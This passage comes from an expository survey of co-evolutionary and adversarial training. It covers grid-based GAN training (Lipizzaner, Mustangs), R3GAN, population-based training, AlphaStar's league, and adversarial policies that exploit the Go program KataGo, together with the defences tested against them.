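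These results are consistent with the idea that co-evolution needs some way to stop the currently best type from taking over, and that either resource sharing or a grid can provide it. With resource sharing, each copy of a rule that always answers 0 gets less credit as the rule spreads, because more copies divide the same amount. On a grid, copies of the rule cannot reach distant regions before the strings there have changed. The success rates of 86 and 47 per cent don't show which technique works better, because Pagie and Mitchell used more than four times as many rules and five times as many generations.

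Keeping different types alive is not enough by itself. In Williams's experiment, resource sharing on a grid kept the hosts' behaviour varied, but without evolving parasites only 12 per cent of runs succeeded. The test was somewhat unfair to resource sharing, because a formula earned credit at a point only if it was almost exactly right there, while the other methods also rewarded near misses. Still, the control runs in Pagie and Mitchell's study support the same conclusion. The evolving tests create pressure to improve, and the grid lets partial solutions survive long enough to do so.

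A grid cannot make up for a badly chosen score. When de Boer changed the target to $x^3+y^3+5x^2+x$, runs with the settings that had previously succeeded 90 per cent of the time never found it. The function's values are largest in one corner of the input range, where a formula's errors also tend to be largest, so all the parasites gathered there and the hosts never learned the rest of the function. The runs began to succeed only after de Boer measured each error relative to the correct value.

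## Image generators trained on a grid: Lipizzaner and its successors

The rules and test strings in the density classification experiments changed only through random mutation. In 2018, researchers at MIT built Lipizzaner, which puts image-generating neural networks on a similar grid and also trains them by gradient descent. The researchers wanted to know whether a grid could stabilize a kind of training that often breaks down.

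### Two networks in a contest

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator takes an image $x$, which may be real or generated, and returns $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that it is real. Training uses a minimax objective:

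$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator increases this quantity by rating real images high and generated ones low. The generator affects only the second term and reduces it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. It learns only from how the rating would change if the pixels changed slightly, and has no target image to copy.

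For a given generator, the best discriminator rates an image at $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is how common such images are in the real collection and $q$ is how common they are among the generated ones. If the generator reproduces the real collection exactly, every image gets a rating of one half and neither network can gain by changing alone. Training often fails to reach this point, partly because gradient steps on a minimax objective tend to circle it.

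Another failure, the vanishing gradient problem, occurs when the discriminator wins too easily. The discriminator's rating of an image is $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its raw score. The generator is trained to minimise $\log(1-D)$, whose derivative with respect to $s$ is $-D$, so its training signal is 500 times weaker when its images are rated 0.001 than when they are rated one half. A common fix is to have the generator maximise $\log D$ instead, because the derivative is then $1-D$, which is largest when the generator is losing.

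In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in the training set. Suppose half the real images are 1s and half are 7s, and the generator makes only perfect 7s. The best possible discriminator then rates each 7 as one-third likely to be real and each 1 as certain to be real, so the generator would score better by making some 1s. But the gradient only shows how to improve an image by changing it slightly, and a slightly altered 7 is not a 1. If the generator does eventually switch to 1s, it may switch all its output at once. The discriminator then lowers its rating of 1s, and the generator would score better by going back to 7s.

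### The parallel with co-evolution

Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, matched three failures of GANs with three that researchers in co-evolution had described long before:

| Failure in co-evolution | Failure in GANs |
|---|---|
| Focusing: a candidate specialises in its current opponents' weaknesses | Mode collapse |
| Relativism: scores depend on current opponents and hide a lack of real progress | Discriminator collapse: the discriminator is stuck at a local optimum |
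| Loss of gradient: one side wins every contest | Vanishing gradients |

The last pair matches most closely, since loss of gradient is another name for disengagement. The middle pair matches less closely, because a network can also get stuck at a local optimum on a fixed objective. Focusing and mode collapse both produce a narrow specialist, but mode collapse can also be explained without reference to populations, and that explanation leads to a different remedy.

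Researchers had attributed failures in co-evolution to a lack of variety, and had used grids to maintain it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues therefore tried training GANs on a grid.

### How Lipizzaner works

Each cell of Lipizzaner's grid holds one generator and one discriminator. The grid's opposite edges join up, and a cell's neighbourhood consists of the cell itself and the four cells directly above, below, left and right of it. During each epoch, or pass through the training images, the program does the following for every cell:

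1. It copies in the neighbours' current networks, which makes five generators and five discriminators.
2. It tests all 25 pairings on a batch of images. A network's fitness is its average loss against its five opponents, and the program selects one generator and one discriminator by drawing a few at random and taking the fittest.
3. It trains the selected networks by gradient descent, each time against an opponent drawn at random from the neighbourhood. It also makes small random changes to the learning rate.
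4. It scores all the networks again, replaces the worst generator and discriminator with the best, and puts the best ones in the central cell.

The final product is a mixture of the five generators in one neighbourhood. Each generator has a weight, which is the probability that the next image comes from it. The program changes the weights at random, keeps the changes that improve a measure of image quality, and then returns the neighbourhood whose mixture scores best.

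Lipizzaner's designers call the gradient steps "mutation", but biological mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas a gradient step changes every weight in a direction calculated to help. The system has no recombination either. Its only biological features are selection, migration and random variation in a few settings.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues' first evidence for co-evolution came from a toy problem in which the generator has only two parameters, the centres of two bell curves, and has to match a target made of two bell curves. Ordinary gradient training did badly when both centres started at the same place, because identical parameters receive identical gradients and never separate. Co-evolving populations of ten solved these cases much more often, but they used random mutation, which separates the centres at once. The advantage in these cases may therefore come from the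 random mutation rather than from the contest between populations. If so, it may not carry over to Lipizzaner, which trains its networks' weights with gradients.

The experiments with images are more relevant, although Al-Dujaili and colleagues reported the results mainly as pictures. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. On the portraits, an ordinary GAN collapsed and had not recovered ten epochs later, while the same GAN on a grid of four cells recovered after one epoch. Schmiedlechner, Ng and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lipizzaner* that a healthy network from a neighbouring cell can replace a collapsed one in the next round.

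### Scoring generated images

Most of the later evidence uses the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Toutouh, Nalluru and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised generative adversarial networks with spatial coevolution*, describe the calculation. A network trained to recognise objects turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. If $\mu$ is the average of these lists and $\Sigma$ their covariance, with subscripts $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, then:

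$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A generator that makes only flawless 7s scores badly because its images vary too little. Scores from different collections of images are not comparable.

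A second measure, total variation distance, compares how often each type of image appears in the generated images and in the real ones. With ten equally common digits, it is 0 for a balanced generator and about 0.9 for one that makes only one of the digits.

Schmiedlechner and colleagues used FID to test whether larger grids help, trying sizes from one cell to 12×12. Since a large grid uses much more computing, they ran the one-cell version 2,880 times on MNIST to match the computing effort. The best of those runs scored 22.5, worse than the 21.5 of the worst run on an 8×8 grid, so training many separate GANs and keeping the best one did not match the grid. On the portraits, however, grids of one, four and 16 cells averaged 31.9, 30.3 and 30.6 over ten runs each, with no significant difference.

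### Mustangs and its baseline

Another way to add variety is to vary the generator's loss function. For every batch of images, E-GAN makes three copies of the generator, trains each with a different loss, and keeps the one that does best against a single discriminator. The losses are the original minimax loss, the alternative that avoids vanishing gradients, and a squared error.

Toutouh, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2019), in *Spatial Evolutionary Generative Adversarial Networks*, combined this idea with Lipizzaner and named the result Mustangs. For each batch, every cell picks one of the three losses at random. It trains one generator per batch instead of three, so the extra variety costs almost nothing. The table gives average results on MNIST over 30 runs, with nine hours of computing per run:

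| Method | Mean FID |
|---|---|
| Mustangs | 42.2 |
| Lipizzaner, minimax loss | 49.0 |
| Lipizzaner, alternative loss | 52.5 |
| Lipizzaner, squared error | 371.6 |
| Single GAN, minimax loss | 457.7 |
| E-GAN | 466.1 |

Mustangs beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. Choosing the loss at random also protected it from the squared error, which ruined Lipizzaner when used alone. That could be useful to a designer who doesn't know which loss suits a problem. But on the portraits, Mustangs scored about the same as Lipizzaner with the minimax loss, 36.1 against 36.3. Varying the losses did not make the MNIST images more varied. Mustangs' digits were slightly less balanced than Lipizzaner's, with a total variation distance of 0.18 against 0.17.

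The gap between 42.2 and 457.7 probably overstates the benefit of evolution, because the single GAN was a very poor baseline. Its scores varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12, and about half of its images were 3s. A typical single GAN apparently does far better. Schmiedlechner and colleagues did 2,880 one-cell runs with the same kind of network and the same initial learning rate, and only 52 scored worse than 70, none of them between 140 and 500.

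The grid methods also had an advantage in how their output was chosen. Toutouh and colleagues point out that Lipizzaner and Mustangs use FID to select the final mixture, while E-GAN uses a different criterion and the single GAN has no such step. Any method tends to look better when it is graded by the same measure that selected its output. Grading with other measures as well helps guard against this. *AdvFD* (2026), which trains image generators directly to reduce Fréchet distances, also reports distances based on feature networks not used in training.

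Finally, the comparison is between a mixture of five generators and a single network. Ten generators that had each collapsed to a different digit would form a perfectly balanced mixture, even though training had failed in every one. Finding out what evolution contributes requires comparing evolved mixtures with mixtures of generators trained without evolution.

### Removing selection and migration

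Toutouh, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2020), in *Analyzing the Components of Distributed Coevolutionary GAN Training*, made that comparison by removing selection, migration or both from Lipizzaner. Every version ended with a weighted mixture of generators and used the same number of training steps. The table shows the mean FID over 30 runs on MNIST with a 3×3 grid:

| | With selection | Without selection |
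|---|---|---|
| With migration | 40.9 | 43.6 |
| Without migration | 881.8 | 51.2 |

The version without either component trained nine GANs independently, then combined some of their generators. It scored 51.2, close to Lipizzaner's 49.0 in the Mustangs experiment. Training several ordinary GANs and mixing their output, without evolution, therefore gives almost all of the apparent improvement over the single GAN.

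Migration produced a statistically significant improvement over independent training. The averages exaggerate its size, because one or more bad runs, the worst scoring 112.6, raised the average for independent training. The medians were 46.9 for independent training and 43.1 with migration. Independent training took 38 minutes per run, compared with 87 for migration alone and 88 for the full system, so it could have trained more than twice as many networks in the same time.

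In the version with migration alone, each cell kept its own networks and used its neighbours' networks only as opponents during training. This benefit resembles practice against several opponents more than natural selection. It fits the account of mode collapse as overspecialisation, because a generator that exploits one discriminator's blind spot gains little if its next opponent has a different one.

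Adding selection to migration improved the score from 43.6 to 40.9 on this grid, which was not a significant difference. Selection mattered more on larger grids:

| Grid | Migration and selection | Migration only |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 40.9 | 43.6 |
| 4×4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| 5×5 | 28.7 | 39.1 |

A plausible explanation is that with migration alone, each cell has four partners however large the grid is, so extra cells soon stop helping. With selection, a good network can spread from cell to cell, and a larger grid produces more candidates for the best network. A single network also takes longer to take over a larger grid. On a 3×3 grid with joined edges, a neighbourhood covers five of the nine cells and a network can reach any cell in two moves, so there is hardly any local separation.

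Selection also made training faster. In one 4×4 run, every cell of the full system scored between 80 and 99 after 50 epochs, while cells with migration alone scored between 243 and 351. On the 3×3 grid, the full system improved little after about epoch 100, but the version without selection was still improving when training ended at epoch 200. A longer run might have narrowed the gap further.

The most striking result is that selection without migration failed. Its total variation distance averaged 0.83, close to the value for a generator that makes only one digit. Toutouh and colleagues suggest that selection scored networks against randomly chosen opponents of unknown quality, so the scores were unreliable. But by their own description, the full system scores networks the same way. A more likely cause is that an isolated cell has only five networks of each kind, and repeatedly replacing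 the worst with the best soon fills it with close relatives. A generator that has learned to fool the cell's discriminators then takes over, and no discriminators arrive from other cells that could detect its fakes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a score this bad could also come from a fault in how that version was set up.

More variety in networks' weights does not in itself mean better training, which complicates the idea that a grid works by keeping networks different. Toutouh and colleagues calculated the average distance between generators' weights at the end of the median run. It was 14 for the full system, which produced the best images, 73 with migration alone, and 110 for independent training, which produced the worst images of these three. Selection without migration had a distance of 71 and produced by far the worst images overall. Distance between weights is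 a crude measure of variety, because two networks can have very different weights and produce similar images.

The study shows that contact with other cells helps, but not that the contact has to be local, because none of the four versions let networks move freely across the whole grid. It therefore does not isolate the effect of space as de Boer's shuffling experiment did. The exact layout seems to matter little, since *Signal Propagation in a Gradient-Based and Evolutionary Learning System* (2021) replaced the grid with a ring and matched the grid's results in less time.

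### Keeping old networks or replacing them

Casas and Toutouh (2025), in *Multi-population GAN Training*, dropped the grid altogether and compared ways of choosing which networks survive. They used small populations of generators and discriminators, paired them at random for training, and returned a single generator at the end, which removes the advantage of a mixture. In one method, the trained offspring always replaced their parents. Under elitism, the best networks survived whether they were parents or offspring. A third method ran tournaments among parents and offspring, and a fourth trained the whole population without any selection until the final choice. The table gives the median FID on MNIST over 30 runs:

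| Method | 3 networks of each kind | 5 networks of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Elitism | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Tournaments | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| No selection | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| Full replacement | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| Full replacement, twice as many offspring | 45.2 | 44.1 |

Full replacement and no selection both beat elitism at both sizes. The last row isn't fairly comparable with the others because total training increased with the number of offspring. Without that row, full replacement beats no selection by only 1.2 and 0.5 points. Selection therefore contributed little in these small populations, much as on the 3×3 grid.

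Casas and Toutouh attribute this result to a loss of variety, since the same few networks keep surviving. Another possible reason is that each offspring is a parent with extra training, and elitism discards it if that training doesn't immediately lower its loss, even though loss is only a rough guide to image quality. Outdated scores are the usual risk of elitism in co-evolution, but they can't fully explain the result because the program rescored the parents in every generation.

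Selection helped more on a simpler-looking problem, where the generator had to place points in four separate clusters on a plane. The median run covered one cluster without selection and two with elitism. With full replacement, the median was four clusters in every configuration but one, where it was 3.5, though some runs still missed clusters. Training a population without selection was therefore good enough for handwritten digits but not for these clusters, and the methods ranked differently on the two problems.

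Elitism did better when part of the objective was fixed. *Population-Based Multi-Objective Training of Discriminators for Semi-Supervised GANs* (Sedeño, Chicano and Toutouh, 2026) trained discriminators both to detect generated digits and to classify real ones, with labels for only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The elitist version classified digits most accurately, as one would expect, because a digit's correct label does not depend on an opponent.

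### Remedies without a population

Most researchers tried to fix GANs by changing the loss rather than adding networks. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combined two such changes in R3GAN, a system with one generator and one discriminator.

Their explanation of mode collapse starts from the fact that an ordinary discriminator judges each image on its own. It needs only one boundary between real and generated images, and the generator can succeed by pushing all its images just past that boundary at the same place. The remedy comes from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, whose discriminator judges whether a real image looks more realistic than a generated one. If $s$ is the discriminator's score for realism, the version that Huang and colleagues use has the discriminator minimise the following loss, while the generator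 tries to increase it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(s(x)-s(G(z)))}\big)\Big]$$

The paired loss compares each generated image with a particular real one, which in effect creates a boundary near every real image. According to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, the original loss has exponentially many bad local optima that correspond to missing types of image, while the paired loss has none. But training with the paired loss can still fail to converge.

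To stabilise it, Huang and colleagues add gradient penalties, which penalise the discriminator when its score changes steeply in response to small changes in an image. A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose the real data consist of the number 0, the generator outputs a number $x$, and the discriminator rates how fake a number $u$ looks by the score $yu$. The discriminator wants the gap between the generated and real scores, $xy$, to be large, and the generator wants it small. This is the same game in which gradient steps spiralled outwards. The slope of the discriminator's score is $y$, so a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ changes the updates to:

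$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,(x_t-\gamma y_t)$$

Without the penalty, 100 steps of size 0.1 increased the distance from the solution from 1 to 1.64, but with $\gamma=1$ they reduced it to less than 0.01. The penalty acts like friction on a swinging pendulum. When the generator reaches the solution, the discriminator's slope also tends to zero, so nothing pushes the generator away.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on images that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible types. With the original loss and penalties on both real and generated images, the generator produced 693 types. With the paired loss and the same penalties, it produced all 1,000. When they applied the penalty only to real images, training broke down with either loss. The penalties therefore kept training stable, while the paired loss increased the number of types the generator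 produced. These tests separate the effects of the parts much more clearly than the experiments with grids can.

The new loss alone did less for image quality. Huang and colleagues removed the many special tricks from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, which worsened its FID on a collection of portraits from 7.5 to 12.5. The new loss improved this only to 11.7. A more modern network design, which stable training made possible, then brought it to 7.0. After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 on these portraits, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

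These figures aren't directly comparable to Lipizzaner's, which come from much smaller networks and different images. The two approaches are also compatible, since every cell of a grid could use the paired loss and penalties. However, R3GAN covers every type of image with a single pair of networks, so mode collapse is no longer a strong reason to train a population.

### GANs in 2026

Most image generators now use diffusion or related methods, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. A GAN needs only one step, so it is much faster once trained. GANs are no longer the only one-step generators. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) trains one by another method and reports an FID of 1.29 on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Researchers still train GANs from scratch for some specialised tasks. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing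 R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for instance, uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos from limited data.

Developers increasingly use an adversarial loss to speed up diffusion models. They train a copy of an already trained diffusion model to produce an image in one step, using a discriminator to evaluate the results. This loss usually only supplements other training objectives, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) made it the only objective, apart from a gradient penalty on the discriminator. Its one-step version of the text-to-image model SDXL had a better FID than the original multi-step model.

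ROAD also showed a form of overspecialisation. Its discriminator takes as input each image's features from a fixed, pre-trained network, after the program has mixed them randomly. When the mixing stayed the same throughout training, image quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly declined. Li and colleagues took discriminators from several stages of training and gave them a new random mixing. The average gap between their scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0, so their learning worked only with the original mixing. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. Like migration on a grid, this keeps changing what the generator has to satisfy, but it needs only one discriminator.

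## Leagues of game-playing agents: StarCraft II and Go

Each cell of Lipizzaner's grid copied trained networks from its neighbours. A year earlier, DeepMind had published a similar procedure without a grid, which it used to train its first agents for the video game StarCraft II. The results of adversarial training are easier to check in games than in images, because anyone can train a new opponent and count how often it wins.

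### Population-based training

Training a network requires settings that gradient descent doesn't choose, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Developers usually try many settings in separate runs and keep the best run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let the runs interact instead. Between 10 and 80 networks train in parallel, each with its own settings. In a typical version, the program regularly does the following:

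1. It ranks the networks by their recent scores.
2. It overwrites each network in the bottom fifth with the weights and settings of a random network from the top fifth.
3. It multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and training resumes.

A learning rate of 0.001, for example, becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008. Over many rounds, the settings can follow a schedule that nobody planned.

The copy includes everything the stronger network has learned, whereas biological parents pass on their genes but not their skills. Population-based training depends on the inheritance of acquired traits, an idea associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck that is not part of Darwinian evolution. If networks inherited only settings, each new one would have to repeat the whole training from random weights.

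A toy example shows what this kind of inheritance adds. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, both start at 0.9, and the score is $1.2-a^2-b^2$. One learner's training reduces only $a$, and the other's reduces only $b$. Alone, each gets stuck at about $1.2-0.81=0.39$. But if the weaker learner regularly copies the other's numbers, it can start from an $a$ that is already small and then reduce $b$. The pair then reaches the maximum of 1.2. Jaderberg and colleagues found that most of the gain in this example came from copying, and only a little from changing the settings.

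On real tasks, they compared the method with the same number of independent runs. The method raised the average score from 93 to 106 per cent of human level on 15 three-dimensional game levels, and from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, but only from 36 to 39 per cent on six small StarCraft II tasks. It also improved GANs, even though it selected networks by a different score from the one used in the final comparison.

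On the three-dimensional levels, copying only the weights or only the settings did worse than copying both. Training with the final settings from the start also did worse, so changing the settings during training helped. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

### The StarCraft league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources and build armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Each player controls one of three races, each with its own units. Strategies often beat each other in a circle, so an agent that trains by self-play can cycle through them. In 2019, DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how it learned.

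The networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained for 44 days against each other and against saved copies, which made up the league. By the end, training had produced almost 900 players. There were three types of agent:

| Type | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% saved players, 15% past exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | Never |
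| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them | After every save |
| League exploiters | 6 | Saved players of all types | After a quarter of saves |

A main exploiter trains only to beat the main agents. When it beats all three in more than 70 per cent of games, or reaches a time limit, the program saves a copy for the main agents to practise against. The exploiter then starts again from the imitation network, which encourages it to find a different weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. Both types resemble Hillis's parasites, except that they improve by gradient training rather than by selection.

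Fictitious play would give every saved player equal weight, which wastes games on opponents that an agent always beats. AlphaStar instead chooses opponents by win rate. If $x_B$ is the agent's win rate against player $B$, the probability of playing $B$ next is:

$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

Main agents normally use $f(x)=(1-x)^k$, which favours the hardest opponents, and a larger $k$ favours them more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x)=x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength. This is the learnability score again, applied to opponents rather than mazes, four years before Tzannetos and colleagues used it to choose tasks. With four saved players, the rules give these probabilities:

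| Win rate against the player | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $1-x$ | 0% | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 0% | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 0% | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The first rule matters most when a dangerous strategy is rare. Suppose an agent beats 99 saved players 90 per cent of the time and always loses to one exploiter. With equal weights, it meets the exploiter in 1 per cent of games and can ignore it with little effect on its overall win rate. Weights of $1-x$ raise the exploiter's share of games to 9 per cent, and weights of $(1-x)^2$ raise it to half.

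### What the parts of the league contributed

The finished agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players, compared with 84 per cent for the networks that only imitated people. To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one race and one map. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means more wins against a common set of opponents. The first experiment left out the exploiters and varied how the main agents' opponents were chosen:

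| Opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All saved versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Saved versions chosen by win rate | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half self-play, half chosen by win rate | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced an agent almost as strong as the mixture did, but the agent forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions. The rating did not reflect most of this difference. Training only against saved versions prevented the forgetting but took much longer to produce a strong agent.

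Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole league would do against another league rose from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent. These gains may be partly an effect of the test, because 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run, and agents that had trained with league exploiters were more used to that kind of opponent. Training more agents may also have taken more computation, since the paper doesn't specify whether its limit on training steps applied to each agent or to the whole league.

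Human data made a larger difference than exploiters. Without it, the rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation network raised it to 1,020. Penalising agents for departing from human play, and rewarding them for following strategies sampled from human games, raised it to 1,540. Much of the league's variety therefore came from human play rather than competition between agents.

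The league contained the cycles that its designers feared. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors triples that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain a ratio of 15,000 to one. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and they also improved against 17 held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies. Their results against people are weaker evidence of robustness, because the matches were anonymous and opponents had little chance to study AlphaStar for weaknesses.

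### Evolution or game theory

Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) interpreted the preliminary January 2019 version of AlphaStar as an evolutionary algorithm. In their reading, population-based training provided Lamarckian inheritance, and competition between agents made the system co-evolutionary. Some agents also had individual goals, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit. The paper compares this to quality diversity, a family of methods that search for good solutions of many different kinds.

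This interpretation fits the later version less well. Vinyals and colleagues describe no copying of weights from successful agents to unsuccessful ones. All twelve agents keep training whatever their scores, and a successful main exploiter is reset to its starting weights. The later league is still co-evolutionary, but it has almost no selection between agents, so its gains must come mainly from the choice of opponents.

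Game theory offers another account, which *AlphaStar*'s designers also cite. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, where a policy is a complete way of playing. The method keeps a growing list of policies and repeats three steps:

1. It plays the policies against each other and records the average results in a table.
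2. It uses the table to choose a mixture of the policies, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. It trains a new policy to beat that mixture and adds it to the list.

Suppose the list of policies for rock, paper, scissors starts with only rock. The best reply is paper, which joins the list. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next policy added is scissors, the best reply to paper. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and the search ends because no reply beats that mixture. If the method always trained against only the newest policy, it would cycle through the three forever. Training against all the policies with equal weights is a form of fictitious play.

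The game-theoretic account explains why a league should keep an exploiter that performs poorly overall. Selection by average win rate would probably eliminate it, but a single weakness that it exposes can change the best mixture. Like fictitious play, PSRO depends on finding near-perfect replies. Training several policies in parallel can speed up the process, but it can also keep the process from ever approaching an equilibrium. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) gives examples where two earlier parallel methods fail in this way, and it introduces one that is guaranteed to converge.

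Researchers kept using AlphaStar's methods after the project ended. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that pursue and evade each other, cites earlier work that applied population-based training to the same problem and chose opponents by win rate.

### Weak players that beat superhuman ones

Go is a harder test of self-play because Go programs are so strong. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when the experiments began, learned mainly by playing itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

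In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched further ahead. Its role resembles that of a main exploiter in AlphaStar, except that KataGo did not learn from its losses.

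The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

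A second round of training found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and still won 72 per cent at ten million visits, when a single move can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

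The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level, beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle as in rock, paper, scissors. The attack is also simple enough for people to learn. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

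In self-play, both sides have the same blind spot. If neither side tries to capture such rings, the positions that would expose the mistake hardly ever arise, so training has little chance to correct it. Winning against good opponents is then little evidence that an agent can handle these positions, because good opponents rarely create them.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with these rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how often the adversary won. KataGo used 4,096 visits unless brackets give another number.

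| Defence | Known attack, before | Known attack, after | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, by May 2023 | 97% | 0% (32) | 47% |
| Positions from newer attacks, by May 2024 | 65% | 3% | 75% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 97% | Under 5% (256) | 59% |
| Different type of network | 97% | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The number of visits varies, so the columns do not measure improvement exactly. Even so, every defence largely stopped the known attack and failed against a new one. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with different shapes inside them. One was a new kind, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

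The nine rounds were an explicit arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and adversaries could usually beat every earlier version of KataGo. A test against past opponents, like the one Cliff and Miller proposed, would therefore have shown steady progress on both sides without cycling.

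Yet the final adversary, trained against the final KataGo, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. These adversaries won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. The arms race made KataGo harder to beat when it searched further, but did not remove the weakness. It also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, where the final version lost 66 per cent of games to the 2022 version it had started from.

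An arms race trains the defender on the strategies its opponents happen to use. How far the benefit extends beyond those strategies depends on what the defender learns from them. A person who understands one ring attack can stop all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring first. KataGo seems to have learned to handle individual variations without learning this general rule.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small patches. They trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It had the same weakness, which makes self-play itself a more likely cause. They suggest that playing only against an equal gives a program little incentive to explore.

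### Would broader opponents or more computation help?

Both Go teams thought their results left room for a better defence. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. If finding attacks took much less computing, a defender could practise against far more of them. Wang and colleagues suggested that leagues, PSRO and population-based training might be more robust than self-play.

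The nine rounds don't rule this out, because they used only one line of adversaries, each starting from the last. A league could run several lines at once and restart some of them, as AlphaStar does with its exploiters. But neither team tested a league on Go, so it is unknown how much one would help. The amount of computation each adversary took also doesn't show that attacks were running out. The ninth took about four times as much as the first, but the amount rose and fell in between, and the rule for ending each round changed.

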